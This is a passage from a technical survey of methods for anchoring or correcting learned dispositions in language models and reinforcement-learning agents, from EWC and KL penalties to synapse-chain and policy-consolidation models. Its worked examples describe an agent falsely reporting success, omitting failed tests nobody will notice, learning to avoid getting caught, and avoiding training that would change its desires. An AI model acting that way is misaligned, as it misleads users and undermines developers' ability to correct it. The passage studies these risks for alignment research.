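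The inputs closest to the mistake are the hardest to separate from it. For example, some medical questions have no known answer, and the assistant should keep saying so. If the developer drops the penalty for all medical questions, nothing protects this honesty, and the experiment with coloured points suggests that behaviour so close to the change is the most at risk. The developer could avoid this by dropping the penalty only for wrong answers, as the method for mathematics described earlier does, if they could recognise them.

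With EWC, the equivalent is to recompute the importance values without the inputs that trigger the mistake. Weights that matter only to those inputs then have Fisher values near zero and can change freely. A developer who kept a separate penalty for each stage of training could instead delete the one for the stage that taught the mistake. Online EWC doesn't allow this because it merges all the stages into one running value.

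Chaudhry and colleagues let importance fade instead. Their method, Riemannian Walk, adds a score to each weight's Fisher value for how much that weight lowered the loss during training. These scores would otherwise accumulate and make the network increasingly rigid, so after each task the method averages the old score with the latest one. The first task's contribution halves with each new task and falls to 3% after five more. The running Fisher value fades much faster, because at the published setting each update keeps only a tenth of the previous estimate. As with online EWC, this makes old mistakes easier to correct but also weakens the protection of good dispositions learned earlier.

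Riemannian Walk also rescales both kinds of score to lie between 0 and 1. On the digits, as λ rose from 0.1 to 10,000, its forgetting stayed at 0.16 and its intransigence between 0.12 and 0.14. Chaudhry and colleagues present this stability as an advantage, and it does make the method easier to tune. But a developer who wanted to ease a correction by lowering λ within that range would have gained little.

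### Updating preferences in sequence

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of preferences in turn, covering instruction following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. The model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, including some stored from earlier tasks. One of the method's two parts reduces the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of being the better one, the pair's loss counts for 1% of its usual amount.

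The method then edits the weight changes from each task before keeping them. It discards the weakest components as noise and splits the rest into a part that overlaps with the changes from earlier tasks and a part that does not. It keeps all of the new part and multiplies the overlapping part by a factor between 0 and 1. The best results came from a factor of 0.5. The table shows scores from a language model that judged the answers:

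| Method | Average change on earlier tasks | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay of stored examples | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| L2P, which learns prompts and leaves the model's weights alone | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Training on all six tasks together | – | 57.0 |

L2P forgot nothing but had the lowest final score, which is another form of intransigence. Editing the weight changes produced most of LifeAlign's improvement. Replay reached 55.6 with only this step added, compared with 51.8 with only the reweighted loss added. LifeAlign kept its advantage over replay and over CPPO, another method for sequences of preferences, when Li and colleagues reversed or shuffled the tasks.

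None of the six tasks deliberately reverses an earlier preference, but a reversal would probably be harder than an addition because of the method's design. A change that undoes an earlier one points in exactly the opposite direction, so the method treats all of it as overlap and keeps only half. It scales down an overlapping change by the same factor whether the change reinforces the old preference or contradicts it. If the developer repeats the correction and each round aims for the full remaining distance, the model gets 50%, 75% and then 88% of the way. The stored examples of the old preference are another obstacle. Once the model has learned the correction, it ranks these pairs contrary to their labels, so the loss gives them nearly full weight and pushes the model back toward the old preference. The developer would have to remove those pairs first.

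### After the penalty is removed

If a later developer leaves out the penalty, setting β to zero, any reward gap above zero is enough to overturn a disposition at the optimum. This makes a correction easiest, but it also puts everything else the penalty protected at the greatest risk.

A model that behaved well under a penalty may change quickly once the penalty is removed. According to research cited by Kaczér and colleagues, who did not test this themselves, a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but a little further training without it is enough for the misalignment to spread. The explanation they cite is that becoming harmful in general takes smaller weight changes than becoming harmful in only one field, and is a more stable solution. If so, the penalty would be holding the model in a solution that ordinary training tends to leave.

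A correction could also be lost when the penalty ends. If the assistant answers medical questions properly only because the penalty ties it to a corrected reference, and the training data still reward false modesty, the old habit will return. A correction is safer if the model would keep it without the penalty. The developer can check this by fine-tuning a copy with no anchor and testing it at intervals.

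### Drifting back toward pretraining

A model may tend to return to its old behaviour even without a reward for it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist moving away from the behaviour they learned in pretraining and rebound toward that behaviour when later training disturbs it.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor of its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Under certain assumptions about the data, a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, the disturbance would worsen the fit to the safety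 data a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, and developers train on them one after another.

To test for rebound, researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind of example started with higher scores for safety or positivity, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper for larger Qwen models, which were tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and for versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

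The test for resistance used three checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, each trained on answers written by another. In all 27 comparisons, moving a later checkpoint back toward an earlier one gave a lower training loss than moving an earlier one forward. But some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict. The rebound experiment is also ambiguous, because training on the opposite examples pushes the model away from its safety training whether or not pretraining also pulls it that way.

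Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, addressed this by also using a harmless set of general instructions as the second stage. Safety still declined, and it declined faster if the safety training had been narrow, for example if every refusal followed one template. Their theory explains why. In its simplest form, the rebound from a well-aligned state is proportional to

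P · Σ pᵢ²

where P is the probability of an aligned response and pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token within aligned responses. If every refusal opens with the same token, the sum is 1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 0.1, so the rebound is a tenth as strong. More varied safety data also produced higher safety scores in the first place.

The rebound worked in both directions. Models that had become misaligned through training on bad answers returned to normal after a few steps of training on good ones, much as safe models became unsafe. This is encouraging, but the correction was incomplete. Huang and colleagues trained models on one behaviour, reversed it until the models returned to their original scores, and then trained them on the first behaviour again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. Models corrected for emergent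 misalignment became misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad data. A corrected assistant can thus pass every behavioural test and still be unusually easy to return to its old mistake. The same effect would help to restore honesty that a correction had accidentally damaged.

Some of the speed may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a handful of good examples could reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on differences in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths and kept the content, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The same artefact could have affected Huang and colleagues' runs on emergent misalignment, though it would not easily explain why longer first-stage training led to faster relearning. Their theory and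 experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

Bach and colleagues tested more directly for a pull toward pretraining by measuring the KL divergence of fine-tuned models from both the pretrained model and the aligned one. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the examples with the largest gradients, its KL was 0.51 from the pretrained model and 0.14 from the aligned model. For examples with mid-sized gradients, the figures were 0.68 and 0.06. The large-gradient examples therefore moved the model back toward pretraining. Their gradients also pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights, but only in the final layer (a similarity of 0.104 against 0.102 in one part of the Llama model, and 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct).

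If models drift toward pretraining, how long a correction lasts depends partly on where the mistake came from. Pretraining text contains many answers to medical questions, so an assistant that learned to understate its medical knowledge during fine-tuning would drift back toward answering them, which would help the developer. A mistake that came from pretraining text, such as a popular medical myth, would tend to return after the correction. An anchor to the corrected model is most useful in the second case, but only as long as everyone who trains the model keeps it.

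## Anchoring in agents that keep learning from reward

In the cases so far, a developer trains a model, stops, and later decides whether to train it again. An agent that learns continuously has no such stops, so the developer has to choose when to anchor it. If the agent has several parts that learn separately, the developer also has to choose which ones to anchor.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes an agent that keeps learning from reward, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) and which nobody has built. It would have a fixed reward function, like the innate human responses that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Its world model would learn to predict what happens, and its value function, or critic, would learn to predict how much reward a plan will bring. Byrnes treats the critic's scores as the agent's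 desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's world model, but trying a new activity and enjoying it also changes their critic. An actor-critic agent also has a policy, which proposes actions, and a planner can compare the proposals by imagining their results.

Byrnes worries that the critic will learn the reward function too well, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, an accurate critic will give a high score to a plan that forces people to approve. One remedy is to limit how much the critic can change. His conclusions about this architecture rest on argument, and the experiments described below used much simpler agents.

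### Anchoring the policy

Suppose the honest assistant is such an agent and works on long coding jobs. When a job fails, 99% of the reports its policy network proposes admit the failure and 1% claim success. A very strong KL penalty keeps those proportions constant. But users rate good news more highly, so the critic learns to score claims of success above admissions of failure.

If the planner draws 100 proposals and picks the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a false claim, which the agent then makes. The agent's behaviour has moved by about 2.3 nats, even though the policy network has not moved from its reference. Without the planner, the same anchor would have kept false reports at 1%.

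The developer could instead apply the penalty to the agent's final choices. Byrnes rejects this for brain-like AGI because he expects such an AGI to need strategies that nobody has tried, if only to compete with rogue systems that have no such limits. He also argues that preserving behaviour is different from preserving desires. Someone can want to visit Paris for years without going, so their behaviour would not reveal the desire.

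### Anchoring the critic

An anchored critic's scores can still change, because the critic scores plans using features from the world model. Suppose the critic multiplies the feature "someone will believe something false" by −5 and adds 1 for any plan that saves effort. The agent considers leaving a failed test out of a report. At first the feature has a value of 0.9 for this plan, so the score is −4.5 + 1 = −3.5, and the agent rejects it.

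Over the following months, the world model learns from many more conversations, and the feature comes to respond mostly to signs that someone has noticed a falsehood. Its value falls to 0.1 for an omission that nobody is likely to notice. The score is now −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the agent leaves the test out. The critic's weights have not changed, so an EWC penalty on them would be zero.

Byrnes argues that a concept is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as an agent learns, so a desire attached to the concept shifts with it. In an earlier post, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he asks how a developer would know in the first place that the activity they had labelled "human flourishing" did not stand for a person saying those words. A commenter on the 2025 post was less worried, because models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar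 moral cases. Byrnes anticipates a similar objection in that post and replies that cases that seem strange to us may still be familiar to a language model, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

New desires can also outweigh an anchored one. If the critic learns to add 6 for finishing ahead of schedule, a plan that achieves this by misleading someone scores +1, even with a fixed −5 for misleading. Byrnes's proposal for inserting a desire therefore requires both that the desire never fade and that no other desire become comparably strong. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists a related danger, that desires about outcomes will eventually overwhelm desires to be honest or helpful.

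One way to detect shifting features would be to anchor the critic's scores on stored situations, using features from the current world model, much as dark experience replay anchors logits. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) tested a simpler, related method in agents without such a planner, regularising the value function on stored data. This reduced forgetting when tasks recurred, but the study examined skill at the tasks, not whether a disposition was preserved.

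### Anchoring the world model

Anchoring the world model would keep its features steady, but it would also keep the agent's beliefs out of date. Suppose a green light in the company's testing software used to mean that every test had passed, but after an update it means only that the tests have run. An agent whose world model changes very slowly will keep taking green to mean success. It will falsely report success when tests have failed, even though it is still disposed to report what it believes.

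Byrnes rules out switching off learning in this part, because an agent has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. A developer could instead anchor only the features the critic relies on most. That would reduce drift in the critic's scores but also block some improvements, such as a better understanding of how people are misled.

### What robot benchmarks say about critics

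Experiments on ordinary actor-critic agents seem to favour anchoring the policy alone. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robot tasks learned in sequence, found that regularising the critic harmed performance. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) varied the strength of the critic's anchor from 10⁻¹⁰ to 100 on a sequence from the same benchmark. Very weak anchors made no difference, but stronger ones reduced performance. With behavioural cloning, in which the network also imitates its earlier outputs, average performance fell from 0.82 without a critic anchor to 0.77 at a strength of 0.001, and fell further at higher strengths. This is possibly because a critic learns partly from its own predictions, so any bias from the anchor feeds back into its training.

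This advice does not apply to an agent that plans with its critic. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) explains that the critic in the agents it studies is only a training aid, so forgetting in it does not directly affect what the finished policy does. In the coding example, however, the critic chose the report. *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that the critic may mainly govern behaviour in people and in brain-like AI, and that an agent's values would be easier to inspect and edit in the critic than in its habits of action. Even in the robot benchmarks, a preserved critic might help when an old task returns, because the agent would not have to relearn its values from scratch.

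### Closing gradually or all at once

Whichever part the developer anchors, the anchor's strength can change over the agent's life. In the spring formula, a new pull of strength 1 moves a weight a fraction 1/(1 + λF) of the way to its new value. Suppose λF is 0 in the agent's early life, 1 in the middle and 10 later on:

| Stage | λF | Share of an equally strong pull that gets through | Strength needed to move 90% of the way |
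|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 100% | Any |
| Middle | 1 | 50% | 9 |
| Late | 10 | 9% | 90 |
| Frozen | – | 0% | None is enough |

How well a sudden freeze works depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose the right value for a weight is 0, and misleading data pull it to 1 shortly before the freeze. The weight then stays at 1 permanently. On the gradual schedule, the same data arriving in the middle stage move the weight to 0.5, and a late correction of strength 90 brings it down to 0.05. But if the misleading data arrive after the freeze, the freeze blocks them completely, whereas the gradual schedule lets them move the weight 9% of the way to 1.

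The 9% limit holds only if the spring stays attached to the original value. If the developer re-centres the spring on the latest weights after each round of training, ten late rounds of the same pull move the weight 61% of the way.

To set the schedule, the developer would need to know when the agent has learned the disposition correctly, how strong later pressures will be, and whether they will mostly correct the disposition or corrupt it. The order in which the agent learns its desires also matters. Byrnes suspects that an agent would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the first is more directly connected to how people react. If so, stopping the critic's learning early would preserve the wrong desire. He therefore considers a single stopping time for all desires too crude.

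λ is also a poor guide to λF, because Fisher values fall as a disposition becomes more certain. If certainty rises from 99% to 99.99% while λF is meant to rise from 1 to 10, λ has to grow about a thousandfold.

A schedule could also depend on the situation rather than the agent's age. Byrnes suggests that human compassion works partly this way. He hypothesizes that the brain updates its model of when another person is present or suffering only while people are there, but keeps using the model when they are absent. This would keep people from unlearning compassion for absent friends when harming them has no visible consequences.

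An agent that understands its own training might also avoid situations where rewards would change its desires, just as someone avoids cigarettes so as not to start craving them. This would protect bad desires as well as good ones. Lowering λ would not help correct a bad desire if the agent never encountered the examples that would teach the correction.

Some recent designs adjust the learning rate of each weight separately. In *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026), a connection's learning rate falls when it has recently changed a lot and recovers once it stops changing. The method doesn't need task boundaries or stored weights. But a long-stable disposition would gradually lose its protection, and the method doesn't pull weights back to their old values. *NeuroSynth* (2026), which froze pathways in agents that navigate grid worlds,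 lists adaptive schedules and selective reactivation of frozen pathways as future work.

### Synapses with fast and slow parts

Neuroscientists have studied a related problem in models of single synapses, the connections between neurons. Suppose each synapse has only two strengths, weak and strong, and every new memory sets some of them at random. Zenke and Laborieux explain that old memories fade exponentially, and their lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. If every memory rewrites every synapse, a memory lasts through about 7 later ones with a million synapses, and about 9 with a hundred million. If synapses change less often, memories last longer but each new one is weaker.

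In 2005, Fusi and colleagues proposed the cascade model, which gives each of a synapse's two strengths, weak and strong, a series of hidden states. If a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it stays equally strong but moves to a deeper state, from which it is less likely to weaken. Synapses in shallow states can learn quickly, while those in deep states retain old memories. With a hundred times as many synapses, memories last about ten times as long.

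Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, replaced the discrete states with a chain of continuous variables that pull on one another. They compare the chain to beakers of liquid connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker, u₁, is the strength of the synapse, and learning pours liquid in or takes it out. The levels in the other beakers are hidden. Each hidden level changes according to

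Cₖ · duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁,ₖ · (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ,ₖ₊₁ · (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

where Cₖ is the area of beaker *k* and the *g*'s are the widths of the tubes on either side of it. The last beaker also leaks slowly toward zero.

Each beaker has twice the area of the one before it, and each tube is half as wide as the last. The ratio of area to outgoing tube width, which sets the timescale, therefore grows fourfold at each step. In Benna and Fusi's units, it is 8 for the first beaker and about 2 million for the tenth. A memory's strength falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is its age, so a memory 100 times as old is a tenth as strong. A slower power law would make the fluctuations from accumulated memories grow without limit. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses if the memories are random and unrelated.

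Because liquid flows both ways, the chain works as an anchor that moves at several speeds. With five beakers of areas 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and no leak, a brief burst of training that raises the first level by 1 eventually leaves every level at 1/31, so only 3% of the change remains. The whole change remains if training instead holds the first level at 1 until the other beakers have reached the same level. The averaged reference policy described earlier also follows sustained change, but with a single timescale.

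For the honest assistant, the effects of a week of bad feedback would mostly fade, but years of it would become the new anchor. The chain doesn't measure importance, so it resists a short correction just as it resists a short corruption. The leak also pulls old weights toward zero rather than toward the agent's original dispositions.

### Complex synapses in reinforcement learning

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) first gave such chains to an agent that learns a value for each action in each square of a 10-by-10 grid. The reward moved between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. An ordinary agent relearned slowly after every move, while an agent with three variables per value was slow after the first move but much faster after later ones, because its hidden variables still held what it had learned when the reward was last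 in that corner. This agent acts on its learned values, so it is closer to the planning case than the robot benchmarks are, though it has no world model.

The researchers then trained a neural network alternately on two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling objects, with 20,000 episodes per turn. After training on the catching game, ordinary networks often failed to relearn the pole game at any of the learning rates tried. The network with complex synapses, which had 30 variables per weight, relearned it quickly every time, although it was sometimes slower at the catching game in the first few turns. It also learned the pole game, usually to perfection, without a store of past experience, which the ordinary networks could not do.

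The method phased in the influence of its slow variables over the agent's lifetime. These variables started at random values, which would have held back early learning if they had influenced the faster ones from the start. The second variable began to pull on the first after about 1,200 updates, and the eleventh began to pull on the tenth after about 630,000.

These tests were small, with three runs per agent. In early trials on Atari games, where EWC had worked, agents with complex synapses struggled to match ordinary agents. Training took only 1.5 to 2 times as long, but memory would be a problem for large models. In a model with 8 billion weights, storing 29 extra variables per weight at two bytes each would take 464 GB.

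### Consolidating the policy instead

Remembering old weights does not guarantee remembering old behaviour, because a network's outputs depend on its weights in complicated ways. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the chain of variables with a chain of eight policy networks. Only the first one acts. KL penalties tie each network to its neighbours, and a further penalty ties each one to its own recent version. The strength of this second penalty is

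βₖ = 0.5 · 4ᵏ⁻¹

so it is 0.5 for the first network and 8,192 for the eighth, which changes very slowly.

The eight-network agent controlled simulated bodies, switching between two related tasks every million steps. On average it did better than several versions of PPO. On the hardest pair of tasks, which used humanoid bodies of different proportions, it was the only agent to learn both. In a wrestling game, it trained against the latest version of itself for 600 million steps, and the final agent beat almost all of its earlier versions. PPO agents with a weak KL penalty lost to many of their own earlier versions. PPO agents with a strong penalty forgot little, but were worse than the eight-network agent throughout training.

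The method could be slow to learn at first, probably because all eight networks started as copies of the same untrained policy and kept the agent close to that policy. It also worked less well when the tasks alternated very quickly.

The hidden networks did not work as backups of the agent's earlier behaviour. When Kaplanis and colleagues used them to choose the agent's actions, even the slowest performed badly soon after a task switch, and the visible policy was almost always better. The penalties compare single actions in situations the current policy visits, so they do not ensure that a hidden network can carry out a whole task. To restore an earlier disposition, a developer would still need an ordinary saved copy.

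### Recent successors

*Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) continues the work on synapse models by treating each synapse as the product of two factors. This makes stored memories robust to noise and removes unneeded connections. The model concerns memory, not learning from reward.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) is the most direct successor in reinforcement learning. It tested agents in worlds that change gradually and without clear task boundaries. In one, a simulated body's mass drifted while the agent learned to walk or run. In another, the agent moved through slippery rooms where its actions sometimes failed, and the rewards for a green and a yellow box periodically swapped.

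Chains of fast and slow variables worked better than online EWC, and both worked better than resetting part of the network to keep it plastic. Six or nine variables per weight worked better than three. Ordinary networks still did worse when they were made larger.

The researchers also compared what to consolidate. Some agents learned the value of each action directly. Others split it into

Q = ψ · w

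where ψ, the successor features, predicts what the agent will encounter, and *w* says how rewarding each thing is. Suppose a route leads to the green box 90% of the time and to the yellow box 10% of the time. If green is worth 1 and yellow −1, the route's value is 0.8. When the rewards swap, the value becomes −0.8, but the predictions stay the same.

Consolidating ψ worked best when the environment changed a lot, while consolidating the values directly worked best when a humanoid's mass varied only mildly. Chua and colleagues left *w* free to adapt to the rewards. In the honest assistant, consolidating ψ alone would stabilise its predictions about who will be misled, but not how much misleading them counts against a plan. To preserve that too, a developer would have to anchor *w* as well, and the basic features that ψ and *w* both depend on could still shift.

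The method becomes unstable with Adam, the kind of optimiser most large models use, and its updates to the chain cannot run in parallel, so each added timescale slows training. The experiments also used overall performance as a proxy for plasticity instead of measuring plasticity directly, so they do not show how quickly an agent trained this way would accept a correction.
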